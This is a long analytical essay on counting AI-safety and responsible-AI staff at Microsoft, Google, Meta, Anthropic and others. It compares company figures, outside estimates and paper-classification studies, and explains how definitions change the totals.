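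The group's conclusion still holds despite the problems with its arithmetic. The group asked Microsoft to state who works on extreme risks. In later accounts of its responsible-AI community, the company describes policies, tests and partners but does not say how many people work on those risks.

### The closure of Ethics and Society

Microsoft announced its figure of 350 shortly after closing Ethics and Society, one of its best-known responsible-AI teams, which worked with product designers to turn the company's principles into features. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter *Platformer* in March 2023 that the team had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020, and that a reorganisation in October 2022 had left it with about seven. Microsoft then laid off the remaining members.

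Microsoft's account is compatible with this. The company confirms that the final closure affected seven people and says it had already moved other members to user-research and design teams, while investing more in the team behind its Azure OpenAI Service. It doesn't give the closed team's earlier size or say how many members moved.

Suppose 23 of the team's 30 members moved to other jobs in the company, and responsible AI remained a core part of their work. They would still be among the 350, and the closure would have reduced the total by only seven, or 2%. The company could truthfully report growth to 400 a year later, even though the team had disappeared. If the 23 gradually became ordinary designers instead, the loss was much larger, but other additions could have produced the same published totals.

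Whether the closure mattered depends on what a separate team can do that specialists spread across the company can't. Microsoft argues that no single team could have met its objectives, and that its work on privacy and security had taught it to place people throughout the company. That is plausible, since a designer who attends every product meeting will notice problems that a central team hears about too late. But she reports to a manager with a launch date to meet, and she has fewer colleagues to back her up when she objects. Moving her from a central team to a product team doesn't change the headcount.

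The rise from 350 to 400 is consistent with the closure, but it doesn't rebut criticism of the closure. Anyone who cites one should mention the other. It would also help to know whether the former members can still delay a product, which can't be determined from either number.

### Google, Meta and Amazon

Google's best-known figure, an AI ethics research staff of 200, was a plan for future staffing. In May 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Marian Croak, the vice president in charge, said the company would double its staff to that size over the following years. Google had an obvious reason to want to reassure people, since Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led its ethical AI team, had left before the announcement.

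Google's 200 and Microsoft's 350 are not directly comparable. Google's figure was a target for researchers, with no firm date. Microsoft's counted people already working, including policy and sales staff, and only 129 of them were full time. If all of Google's planned researchers had been full time, they would have outnumbered Microsoft's full-time staff in this count. Google's 2021 plan also doesn't show how many ethics researchers the company employs in 2026.

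Google has reorganised its reviewers since then. *WIRED* reported in January 2024 that the company had split up Responsible Innovation, the team that checked projects against Google's AI principles, and moved some staff to trust and safety. In its February 2025 responsible-AI progress report, Google counted more than 300 research papers on responsibility and safety. This is another activity figure, and a poor measure of review staff, who may never publish.

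Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. *The Information* reported that most of the members would move to the generative-AI product group and others to AI infrastructure. The change would have reduced a count based on the team's name to zero, but a count based on duties might have barely changed at first. Keeping the count of duties accurate would have required checking a year later whether the former members were still testing models for bias or had become ordinary product engineers.

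More recent news from Meta shows why the number of reviews is such a poor guide to the number of reviewers. In May 2025 NPR reported, from internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and social risks. That October, *Business Insider* reported job cuts in Meta's risk organisation, which the company linked to its move towards automated checks. A company in this position could publish a rising number of risk reviews every year while employing fewer and fewer people to carry them out. (The reviews covered changes to Facebook, Instagram and other products as well as AI, so only some of these jobs would belong in a responsible-AI count.)

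These changes were part of a longer run of cuts. According to Bloomberg Law, layoffs across the technology industry had "gutted" trust and safety teams at companies including Meta and Google by the time Microsoft closed Ethics and Society. Subtracting those layoffs from a responsible-AI count requires first checking what work the laid-off staff did.

The *Financial Times* reported in March 2023 that Twitch, Amazon's video-streaming subsidiary, had cut its AI ethics team and made its product teams responsible for problems such as bias. Anyone counting Amazon's responsible-AI staff has to decide whether to include subsidiaries like Twitch, and then do the same for every other company in the comparison. Microsoft's reports, for example, cover GitHub and LinkedIn products but don't make clear whether the 400 included people at either company.

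Amazon also shows how responsible-AI staff as a share of all employees can mislead. It employs roughly 1.5 million people, most of them in warehouses and delivery, while Microsoft had about 220,000 employees in 2023. If both companies had 400 responsible-AI staff, the share would be 0.18% at Microsoft and 0.03% at Amazon. The difference would reflect the size of Amazon's warehouse and delivery workforce, not either company's attention to AI.

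### Questions to ask about a published figure

A journalist or researcher who receives a responsible-AI total from a company could reply with the following questions:

- **What did someone have to do to be counted?** Ask for the minimum share of working time. If the company has no minimum, ask whether "champions" and people who have only completed a course are in the total.
- **How many work on it full time, and how many hours do the others give?** An approximate average is enough to turn a headcount into a usable range.
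- **Which teams are included?** Red teams, research divisions, trust and safety, subsidiaries and contractors make the most difference.
- **What date does the figure refer to, and is the definition the same as last time?** If the definition has changed, ask for last year's total under the new one.
- **Where did the additional people come from?** New hires, employees who changed jobs and employees who were given an extra duty should be listed separately.
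- **Which teams closed or shrank, and what do their former members do now?** A company that says it "embedded" them should be able to say how many still work on responsible AI after a year.
- **How much of the time goes to weapons, serious cyberattacks and loss of control?** Without an answer, the figure can't go into a narrow count, even if the company calls it a safety figure.
- **If the company gives a percentage, what is it a percentage of?** Ask whether the larger group includes the lawyers and policy staff in the total.

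Few press offices will answer all eight questions. The most useful answer is the number of full-time staff, with a list of their teams, because readers can compare it from year to year without guessing how much time other staff spend on the work.

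## Reading outside estimates of safety staff

When a company won't say how many people work on safety, journalists and researchers sometimes estimate the number themselves, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, team web pages and published research. These estimates don't depend on how the company wants to present itself. But outsiders can't see how employees spend their hours, and they rarely explain whether they counted people who work on fairness or ethics.

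### The 373 people in the Bloomberg column

Olson asked the AI companies for staff numbers for her March 2026 column, but they declined. She then turned to glass.ai, the London firm whose estimate of Microsoft's AI workforce the Center for AI Policy had used in 2024. According to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. Of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, it identified 373 as working full time on making AI systems safe and trustworthy.

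Olson defines safety work by example: aligning AI tools with human values, keeping them secure, and making sure they don't send users "spiralling into psychosis". The last isn't catastrophic-risk work, so the count of 373 isn't limited to that field. She doesn't mention fairness, bias or ethics review. Two glass.ai analysts could reasonably have disagreed about whether to count a fairness researcher. NIST includes fairness among the traits of "trustworthy" AI, but none of Olson's three examples resembles fairness research.

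This uncertainty probably doesn't change the share much. If 75 of the 373 work on fairness, ethics or users' mental health, excluding them lowers the share from 3.4% to 2.7%. If glass.ai instead left out 75 fairness and ethics staff, adding them raises the share to 4.1%. Olson's main claim, that safety staff are a small minority, holds in both cases.

Glass.ai deliberately searched widely and included people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting security flaws. These participants usually work for someone else, so they don't belong in a share of employees, and probably few of them work full time on a company's safety.

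According to Mint, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that the estimates were too low but wouldn't supply better ones. Anthropic's objection was the most informative, because it said that glass.ai's figure of 119 was well below the number of "people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI". That description is close to a narrow definition of safety staff, while glass.ai used a broader one. If Anthropic is right, glass.ai must have missed many people who work on catastrophic risk, and how fairness staff were counted can't explain the gap.

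Anthropic also said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, so many of the missing people may have profiles that don't mention safety. Still, only a very large undercount would change the overall picture. For the four companies' share to reach 10%, glass.ai would have had to miss about two people for every one it found.

The denominator is also uncertain. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi (2026) quotes staff totals that Andrew Trask took from LinkedIn in July 2026 to work out what share of employees had signed the letter: 5,567 for Anthropic, 10,473 for OpenAI and 10,219 for "Google / DeepMind". They add up to 26,259, more than double Olson's total, even though they leave out xAI.

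Four months of hiring seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. Olson puts DeepMind's workforce at about 4,000, so the LinkedIn figure may include people from other parts of Google. Dividing glass.ai's 119 by Anthropic's LinkedIn total gives 2.1%, but that combines a numerator from March with a denominator from July, by which time Anthropic had presumably hired more safety staff too. (Nobody should use the 546 Anthropic signatories as a safety headcount either, because a salesperson can sign an open letter.)

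Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) also found low shares of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. It estimates that the safety team makes up under 5% of all staff at one company, under 3% at two, under 2% at another and under 1% at the last. These are rough upper limits because the reviewers used only public information and spent about two hours on each entry. Their definition of safety excludes most fairness work, although their lists of safety teams are broader than the definition.

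### McAleese's estimate of the whole field

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) tried to count safety workers everywhere, including universities, charities and government bodies. He estimated about 600 FTE in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. In 2022 he had estimated 300 and 100. His figures have no denominator because he wanted to measure the field's growth, not its share of a larger total.

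He used Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to find organisations that focused on or contributed significantly to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the work people do. He then estimated their staff numbers from their websites. At many of the non-technical organisations only some people work on safety, so he guessed the fraction. An institute with 60 employees might add 15 full-time equivalents (FTE) to the total.

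Whether McAleese's total included fairness and ethics staff depended on who employed them. The non-technical list gives 15 FTE each to the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, both of which work largely on AI's present effects on people. The companies' entries are much narrower. OpenAI has 15 technical FTE and 10 in governance, Google DeepMind has 30 and 10, Anthropic has 40 technical FTE, and Meta has 5. These numbers are too small to include many responsible-AI staff. An ethicist at the Ada Lovelace Institute could therefore be counted while someone with nearly the same job at Google was not.

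The list also gives 25 FTE to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. A researcher there replied that the centre covers a broad range of governance, ethics and humanities topics, and that "maybe a quarter" of the work was relevant to governing very advanced AI. The correction is easy to work out:

25 × ¼ = 6.25 FTE, which is 18.75 fewer than in the list

Counting only a quarter of the Cambridge centre's FTE lowers the non-technical total from 489 to about 470 and the total for the field from about 1,100 to about 1,080, a drop of less than 2%. The researcher expected a similar problem at other broad groups, such as Ada. If a quarter were also right for Ada and AI Now, the three organisations' combined count would fall from 55 FTE to about 14, and the non-technical total would fall by 8% to about 448. But a quarter was only a guess for Cambridge, and nobody has shown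 that it is right for the other two. McAleese accepted that he might have overestimated and offered to lower the centre's figure.

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, in Berkeley, thought the list's larger error was undercounting. It gave his centre 10 FTE, but he would have said 18, a difference that offsets nearly half of the Cambridge correction. He also pointed out that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, which left out people who did safety work elsewhere. He said some "Responsible AI" initiatives at American universities might belong in the list too, depending on the definition of safety.

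That condition matters because the two researchers' suggestions lead to different totals. Removing the Cambridge ethicists moves the figure towards a narrow count, while adding university responsible-AI programmes moves it towards a combined total. Someone who did both would have a more detailed list but no consistent definition of who belongs on it.

It is also unclear whether a much larger group should count as safety staff. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTE "in some sense" work on adjusting models' behaviour, mostly in the teams that train models further after initial training. McAleese's entries for the four AI companies add up to only 110, so he must have left most of these people out. Some of them presumably reduce racist or abusive output as well as making models follow instructions. Including them would change his technical total far more than any correction for Cambridge.

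Estimates of Anthropic's safety staff depend heavily on the counting rule. McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 40 FTE in September 2025, and glass.ai found 119 people six months later. The company was growing quickly, but it probably didn't triple its safety staff in that time.

There may soon be a better estimate. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes an effort over several weeks in spring 2026 to find every organisation working on AI safety, along with its headcount and annual spending. The work was for MATS Research, part of a training programme for safety researchers, and according to the notes, MATS was expected to publish the results later in 2026. The work also relied almost entirely on public information, so readers should check how it treats broad institutes like the one in Cambridge.

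### Older figures for alignment and AGI safety

The investor Ian Hogarth wrote in an April 2023 essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, that 2% of DeepMind's total staff and about 7% of OpenAI's worked on alignment. He put the total across the main companies trying to build AGI at fewer than 100 researchers. He took the numbers from the 2021 edition of the *State of AI* report, which he co-writes, so they describe the companies before ChatGPT.

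Hogarth's count of alignment researchers leaves out most fairness staff. But one of his examples of alignment work is GPT-4's refusal to help a user get bigoted language past Twitter's filters. A responsible-AI team could reasonably say that it does the same kind of work.

Hogarth's 2% and Olson's 3.4% don't establish that safety's share has grown, because his figure covers alignment staff at one company in 2021, and hers covers a broader group at four companies in 2026.

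*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), published in *Fortune* in August 2024, reports an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until that April. He said that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety were left. That is a fall of 47%, though both numbers are approximations by one former employee who had left four months earlier. He did not give OpenAI's total headcount.

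Goldman notes that other people at OpenAI worked on the safety of its current models, so the 30 did not include them, and presumably did not include fairness staff either. If these other groups had 70 people and none of them left, the combined total would have fallen from 100 to 86, or 14%. Goldman also reports that AGI safety researchers developed some of the most effective ways to stop current models from using racist language. Losing 14 of these researchers could therefore weaken work on present harms even if no fairness researcher resigned.

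The Future of Life Institute has demanded that OpenAI rebuild its lost safety capacity. If the institute meant AGI safety staff, Kokotajlo's figure of 30 is also one possible baseline for that demand. The institute's grades for current harms can't replace a staff count, because a company with ten fairness researchers could get the same B- as one with a hundred.

### Job postings

Job advertisements are tempting evidence for outsiders because companies write them themselves. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed open roles in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Their discussion doesn't give a separate figure for safety or responsible-AI roles.

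The research share of job listings can't replace a count of safety staff, because it includes people hired to make models more capable. It may also miss an ethics reviewer who works in the legal department. The numbers are also small. OpenAI's 21 open roles in chip development were 3% of its listings, which implies roughly 700 listings, about 50 of them in research. Only some of those 50 would be in safety research.

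Even a perfect classification of the postings wouldn't give a staff count. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing, or might not exist yet. One posting can also lead to ten hires or none.

The estimates differ on nearly every point that matters for a comparison:

| Estimate | People or roles included | Evidence | Denominator | Fairness and ethics staff |
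|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson, 2026 | Staff making AI "safe and trustworthy" at four companies | LinkedIn, company websites, news | More than 11,000 employees | Unknown |
| Arb Research, 2025 | Safety teams at five companies | Public information | All staff at each company | Mostly out by definition, but some listed teams may include them |
| McAleese, 2025 | FTE at organisations working on safety | Websites and online searches | None | Partly in at institutes, mostly out at companies |
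| Hogarth, using 2021 data | Alignment staff | Research for an annual report | Total headcount | Mostly out |
| Goldman, 2024 | AGI safety staff at OpenAI | One former employee | None | Presumably out |
| Denain and Hutcheson, 2026 | Open research roles | Company hiring pages | All open roles | No separate figure |

### Three rules for sorting staff

Outsiders can identify safety staff by their team's name, their job title, or whether their work fits a safety research agenda, and they often combine these criteria. Each criterion leads to a different mistake in classifying fairness staff.

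One way to count safety staff is by team name, including everyone on a team called something like "Safety Systems". This is quick, but a narrow count would then include a fairness researcher on that team and exclude one who does the same work on a "Responsible AI" team.

Arb Research's review defines AI safety as technical work to prevent future systems from having large unintended effects, and it sets misuse aside. Yet the 13 Anthropic teams it lists include Trust and Safety, Societal Impacts and Model Welfare, so adding up the members of all 13 would give a broader count than the definition allows. The same method would find few people at Meta, where safety is "integrated into" capabilities research.

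An estimate based on job titles counts people whose titles contain words such as "safety" or "alignment". It misses fairness staff with ordinary titles, such as user-experience researchers, and alignment researchers whose title is "member of technical staff". Adding "trust" or "responsible" to the search finds more fairness staff, but also people who handle spam and abusive accounts. Employees write their own LinkedIn profiles, so the count can also include a fairness researcher who calls herself an AI safety researcher because recruiters search for that phrase.

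Some estimates count staff by research agenda, looking for people who work on listed topics such as scalable oversight and interpretability. This gets closer to what people do. But a narrow count may include all the hours of a fairness researcher who uses interpretability to explain a biased hiring model, while excluding a colleague who only measures error rates. It can also easily miss ethics reviewers and governance officers, who may never publish anything. Published work is an uneven guide even to what researchers do, because companies differ in what they choose to release, as *how much of ai labs research is safety* warns.

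Suppose a company has only four people doing either kind of work:

| Employee | By team name | By job title | By research agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness researcher on the "Safety Systems" team, with the title "research engineer" | In | Out | Out |
| Ethics reviewer in the legal department, with the title "AI safety programme manager" | Out | In | Out |
| Fairness researcher on the "Responsible AI" team, with the title "research scientist", who uses interpretability | Out | Out | In |
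| Alignment researcher on the model-training team, with the title "member of technical staff" | Out | Out | In |

A correct narrow count includes only the alignment researcher, for a total of one. The team-name and job-title rules also give a total of one, but each counts the wrong person. The research-agenda rule counts both the alignment researcher and a fairness researcher, for a total of two.

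For a narrow count, the research agenda is usually the best of the three despite this error, at least when the counter checks what each person works on. For a responsible-AI count, it's probably the worst, because so much of that work is reviewing products and writing rules. A counter who wants both figures may need a different counting method for each and should say so.

### Comparing an outside count with a company's figure

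Suppose two companies each have the same staff as the imaginary developer from earlier, with 20 people working on catastrophic risk and 40 who have some responsible-AI duties.

The first company announces that it has 40 people working on responsible AI. The second publishes nothing, so a researcher makes a narrow count from LinkedIn and finds 15 of the 20. A journalist who puts the two figures in one chart will conclude that the first company has nearly three times as many safety staff as the second.

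Most of the gap comes from counting different people. The 40 doesn't include anyone who works full time on catastrophic risk, and the 15 includes only those people. Part of the gap comes from using headcount instead of FTE, because the 40 people do only 16 FTE of work. The rest comes from the five people the researcher missed. Correcting only some of these problems can reverse the comparison without making it fair. With both figures in FTE and nobody missing, the first company would have 16 and the second 20, so the second would appear to have more safety staff, although the figures would still count different kinds of staff.

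Microsoft's 400 responsible-AI staff are ten times the 40 FTE that McAleese estimates for Anthropic, but the difference doesn't show that Microsoft does more to prevent catastrophe or that Anthropic neglects fairness.

Subtracting an outside estimate of catastrophic-risk staff from a company's combined total doesn't reliably give the number of responsible-AI staff either, because the remainder includes any catastrophic-risk researchers the outsider missed. For example, if a company reports a combined total of 60 and an outsider finds 15 of its 20 catastrophic-risk researchers, the remaining 45 people include the five the outsider missed.

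A fair comparison of the two companies requires applying the same rule to both, but even a crude rule can be good enough. If a LinkedIn search misses a quarter of the catastrophic-risk staff at each company, it will find 15 of the 20 at each and correctly show that the numbers are equal. The search becomes unreliable if one company puts "safety" in its job titles and the other calls everyone a "member of technical staff".

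## Checking a staff count against published research

Research papers list their authors and usually the authors' employers, so an outsider can use them to check a company's staff figure without the company's help. Suppose the imaginary developer says 20 people work on catastrophic risk. A researcher collects every paper from the past two years with an author at the company, sorts the papers by subject, and finds 14 of the company's employees listed on the catastrophic-risk papers.

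That fits a claim of 20, since the other six may not have published anything. It wouldn't fit a claim of 10, unless several authors had left or only helped out. If the company named its 20 safety staff and most of their papers were about biased hiring software, it would be using "safety" more broadly than many readers assume.

The check gives a headcount, not full-time equivalents, because an author list includes both the engineer who ran one experiment for two weeks and the colleague who spent a year on the project. The result also depends on how the researcher sorts the papers, and people who have sorted papers on a large scale have done it very differently.

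### Sorting 69,290 conference papers

Silva and Oduro tested their argument about race and AI safety on papers from four machine learning conferences, three language processing conferences and three ethics conferences between 2020 and 2025. They collected 69,344 papers and dropped 54 that had no usable abstract. Language models then classified the remaining 69,290 using their titles and abstracts.

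In the first stage, a DeepSeek model put each paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. Silva and Oduro told it to choose ethics or safety when the class was unclear, because the second stage could remove papers but not recover them. This left 8,374 papers. In the second stage, a related model rated how central the ethics or safety concern was to each paper, and Silva and Oduro dropped those that treated it as a side note. That left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers, or 9.2% of the corpus.

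They chose a narrow definition of safety on purpose. It covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and they adopted it because those are the risks that trigger action under developers' own frameworks. They also wrote rules for borderline cases, which anyone sorting a company's papers could borrow:

| What the paper is about | Class |
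|---|---|
| Social bias in a language model | Ethics, unless the paper treats it mainly as a safety problem |
| How a model represents things or reasons internally | Safety |
| Explanations for people affected by a decision | Ethics |
| Training methods that protect private data | Ethics |
| Attacks that extract data from a large language model | Safety |
| Robustness of a narrow image-recognition model | Reliability |

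Under these rules, two privacy researchers at the same company could be classified differently because one designs protections and the other breaks them.

Silva and Oduro acknowledge that fairness papers fall outside safety partly because of the rule on social bias. So they separately recorded the vocabulary each abstract used, regardless of how they had classified the paper. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in safety terms, which suggests that the people doing this work rarely think of it as safety research.

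To check the sorting, Silva and Oduro ran samples through a second model from a different family. The two models agreed on 98% of first-stage decisions about whether to keep a paper. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement), was 0.89.

The models agreed less about whether a concern was central enough for a paper to stay in. They gave the same answer for 85% of papers, but kappa was only 0.46. About 77% of the screened papers passed this test, so two models that passed papers at random at that rate would agree roughly 65% of the time. Still, the weak test doesn't change the balance between the fields much, since safety makes up 38% of the papers before it and 34% after.

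One of the two authors then read the abstracts on which the models disagreed, and agreed with the study's labels in 96 of 131 cases. The first stage did worse, with the human reader preferring the second model's answer in 18 of 30 disagreements. In all 18, the study had kept a paper it should have dropped. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so any mistakes they shared are still in the data.

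### Seven times as many papers

The yearly totals show what happens when someone adds the two kinds of research together:

| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 | About 38-fold |
| Ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 | About 4-fold |
| Both together | 352 | 2,495 | About 7-fold |
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | About 3-fold |

The combined figure of sevenfold growth is nearly double the growth of ethics research and only a fifth of the growth of safety research, the field that matters to a reader interested in catastrophic risk. The combined series also hides the rise in safety papers' share of the total, from 10% in 2020 to 51% in 2025. A combined staff total can hide the same kind of shift.

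Both fields grew partly because the conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers. As a share of accepted papers, ethics rose only from 4.6% to 6.0%, while safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. Safety's 38-fold growth is so large partly because it started from 34 papers. Much of the rise came late, with 160 safety papers in 2023 and 580 in 2024.

The mix of papers that Silva and Oduro counted as safety changed over the same period. In 2020, more than half were about understanding models, mostly through interpretability. By 2025 that share had fallen to a third, and 60% were about attacking, testing or constraining models. A company that kept the same ten interpretability researchers throughout would have gone from doing the most common kind of safety work to doing a less common one.

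### The 28 papers on the most dangerous capabilities

Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) deal directly with the dangers people usually mention when explaining why AI safety matters. Silva and Oduro found 14 papers on scheming and deception, 11 on testing for dangerous capabilities, two on controlling models that might be working against their developers, and one on biological risk. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training account for 72% of the safety papers.

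Silva and Oduro conclude that catastrophic risks are almost absent from the field's peer-reviewed output. This is right about those four topics, but many researchers would want to add others, such as scalable oversight, which has 113 papers. Interpretability is another candidate, since many of its researchers hope to catch a deceptive model by looking inside it. Some interpretability papers, though, are probably motivated more by curiosity or product quality than by fear of catastrophe, and an abstract often doesn't show which motive was stronger.

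The number is also low because the corpus leaves out preprints, journals, workshops and industry reports. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked at preprints and company websites as well, and found nine papers on evaluating dangerous capabilities from just three companies in 31 months. The ten conferences accepted 11 such papers from the whole world in six years. Anyone who checked only conference papers to see whether a company employs people to test for weapons risks would probably conclude, wrongly, that it doesn't.

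Fairness researchers are easier to find at conferences, but only if the checker looks beyond the specialist ethics ones. About two-thirds of the ethics papers appeared at the machine-learning and language-processing conferences, so a search limited to the three ethics venues would have missed them.

### The same papers under a broader definition

Roytburg and Miller drew on many of the same conferences but defined safety more broadly, including robustness, uncertainty and explainability. They searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove papers on other topics, which left 6,442. They classed 44.6% of these as safety, 45.9% as ethics and 9.5% as mixed.

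That is nearly an even split, whereas safety made up only about a third of Silva and Oduro's papers. An appendix to *Whose Safety?* makes it possible to see why, because Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers that appear in both studies and compared the labels. Multiplying out their percentages, and counting explainability as safety for Roytburg and Miller, gives roughly this:

| The same 4,317 papers | Roytburg and Miller | Silva and Oduro, first stage |
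|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2,226 | 680 |
| Ethics | 2,091 | 1,940 |
| Neither | 0 | 1,700 |
| Safety as a share of safety plus ethics | 52% | 26% |

Changing the definition halves safety's share of the same set of papers. Most of the difference is unrelated to fairness. Silva and Oduro agreed with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of their safety labels, excluding explainability. They moved nearly a third of those safety papers to reliability, another third to general machine learning, and only about a tenth to ethics.

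Both studies would class fairness researchers in nearly the same way, although arguments about staff counts are usually over whether to include them. The studies differ on engineers who make image classifiers work on blurred photographs. A company that counts these engineers could report a much larger safety team than a rival that doesn't, even if neither counts anyone who works on bias.

An older paper, *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), used an even broader definition. It divided the field into technical safety, AI ethics and AI policy, and put fairness and privacy under technical safety. By that definition, a combined total of safety and fairness staff is the safety total. A company can therefore cite the paper to defend a combined total, but it should then use the same definition for every year it reports.

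Another study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), compares 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. These totals are nearly equal because of how the papers were collected, so they are not good evidence for the even split. For ethics, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took the complete proceedings of two conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took 383 papers from their earlier review and added 1,397 from selected laboratories, institutes and individual researchers. A longer or shorter list of institutes would have changed the balance.

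Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh wanted to compare the subjects that the two fields study, and their collection is reasonable for that purpose. It can't show which field is larger or what proportion of staff a company should have in each.

### Who writes papers with whom

Author lists can also test the claim that a company's fairness and alignment staff work as one team. If they do, some fairness staff should have co-written papers with alignment staff. Such co-authorship seems fairly uncommon across the research field, though the best-known figure needs careful interpretation.

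Roytburg and Miller's figure of 83.1% for collaborations within one field covers only authors with at least two papers: 1,233 who used only safety terms, 1,003 who used only ethics terms and 2,328 who used both. They also reported that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers.

These percentages show who is in the 83.1%. Take 100 collaborations between pairs of safety researchers. For these to be 73.5% of the safety side's total, there must be about 36 collaborations across the divide. For those 36 to be the remaining 31.8% on the ethics side, there must be about 77 between pairs of ethics researchers. The share that stays within one field is then:

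(100 + 77) ÷ (100 + 77 + 36) = 83.1%

The sum cannot include the 2,328 mixed authors, so the 83.1% almost certainly describes collaborations among people whose own papers were all in one field. These people make up slightly less than half of the authors. The figure is still good evidence of separation within that group, since random pairing would keep only about half of their collaborations within one field. It is much weaker evidence that researchers in general avoid working with people in the other field.

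The word lists add further doubt. Roytburg and Miller's safety terms include "testing" and "validation", so a fairness paper that mentions validating a method could count as "mixed". Used alone, the ethics terms also matched 56% of the test papers they should have missed. The language model removed many irrelevant papers, and two human readers largely agreed with its decisions, but the word lists still determined whether a paper was labelled "safety", "ethics" or "mixed".

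Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between safety and ethics research are fragile because they depend on a few well-connected people. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and found that the best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of these chains. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people in any research network write with many others.

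Several joint papers by a company's fairness and alignment staff would be decent evidence for a claim that they work together. A lack of joint papers would be weak evidence against it, because the staff may share tools or review each other's releases without writing anything up.

### Counting the companies' own papers

The conference studies cover everyone who gets a paper accepted, including university researchers and students. Silva and Oduro don't separate company authors from the rest, so the 38-fold growth in safety papers is weak evidence about hiring at any particular developer. Checking a company's figure requires a dataset that records where authors work.

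Delaney and colleagues collected papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that were relevant to "safe AI development", which they defined as developing systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. They included papers dated between January 2022 and July 2024 that either appeared on one of the companies' websites or had a first author from one of them. They found 80.

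Neither these criteria nor the names of the 11 research categories mention bias or fairness. A bias paper belongs only if the bias could contribute to a large-scale accident or misuse. A study showing that a chatbot gives women worse career advice would probably not qualify. Research on reducing risks from systems already in use is also outside the scope, which excludes many of the cases in which a company would study bias.

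The narrow count still includes some work on present harms. Its largest category, with 31 papers, covers better ways of training models on human feedback. Delaney and colleagues note that such training also helps to stop chatbots from being offensive or insensitive. The count could therefore include an engineer who reduced a model's racist output this way, but it would leave out a colleague who measured that output.

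Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compiled a broader dataset for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counting "safety and reliability" papers about generative AI from five companies and six American universities. Their definition covers a product both before and after release, and one of its eight categories is "Ethics and Bias".

| | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
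| Companies | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | The same three, plus Meta and Microsoft |
| Period | January 2022 to July 2024 | January 2020 to March 2025 |
| Company papers | 80 | 383, or 255 adjusted for outside co-authors |
| Papers per month | 2.6 | 6.1, or 4.0 adjusted |
| Fairness papers | Out, unless relevant to large-scale risks | In |

The definition explains only part of the gap between 80 and 383, because Strauss and colleagues also covered two more companies and about twice as many months. Per month, the gap shrinks from nearly fivefold to a bit more than double, and adjusting for outside co-authors reduces it further.

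That adjustment matters because companies and universities often write papers together. Suppose a paper has ten authors, four of them from OpenAI, and the first author works at a university. A simple count gives OpenAI one paper. Strauss and colleagues give it 0.4, while Delaney and colleagues give it one if the paper is on OpenAI's website and zero if it isn't. All three methods are defensible, but someone comparing two companies has to use the same method for both.

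Counting fairness research adds fewer company papers than one might expect. Strauss and colleagues write in their summary that ethics and bias research "now only receives attention from academic researchers", but in the body of the paper they make the weaker claim that it is far more prominent in academic work. The stronger claim would imply that Microsoft's hundreds of responsible-AI staff publish almost nothing on bias in generative AI.

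The stronger version may be wrong for three reasons. Strauss and colleagues put each paper in only one category, so a paper on training a model to be less biased might count as alignment. They used language models to assign the categories, and don't report how often a person or a second model agreed. They also found papers mostly by searching for terms such as "language model" and "GPT", so they would usually miss a fairness study of an ordinary credit-scoring model, although a lot of fairness research has been done on models of that kind.

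One of their keyword searches suggests that companies publish little on some classic fairness problems. After the adjustment, only about five company papers in more than five years mentioned advertising, marketing, hiring or recruiting, compared with 16 from the universities. The search wasn't limited to papers about discrimination, so presumably even fewer dealt with biased hiring.

*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024) uses another definition of responsible-AI research, the critical examination of AI's ethical, social and legal dimensions. A paper on who is liable for a wrongly refused loan would clearly qualify. A paper presenting a new algorithm for equalising error rates might not, although the person who wrote it belongs in a responsible-AI staff count by any sensible standard.

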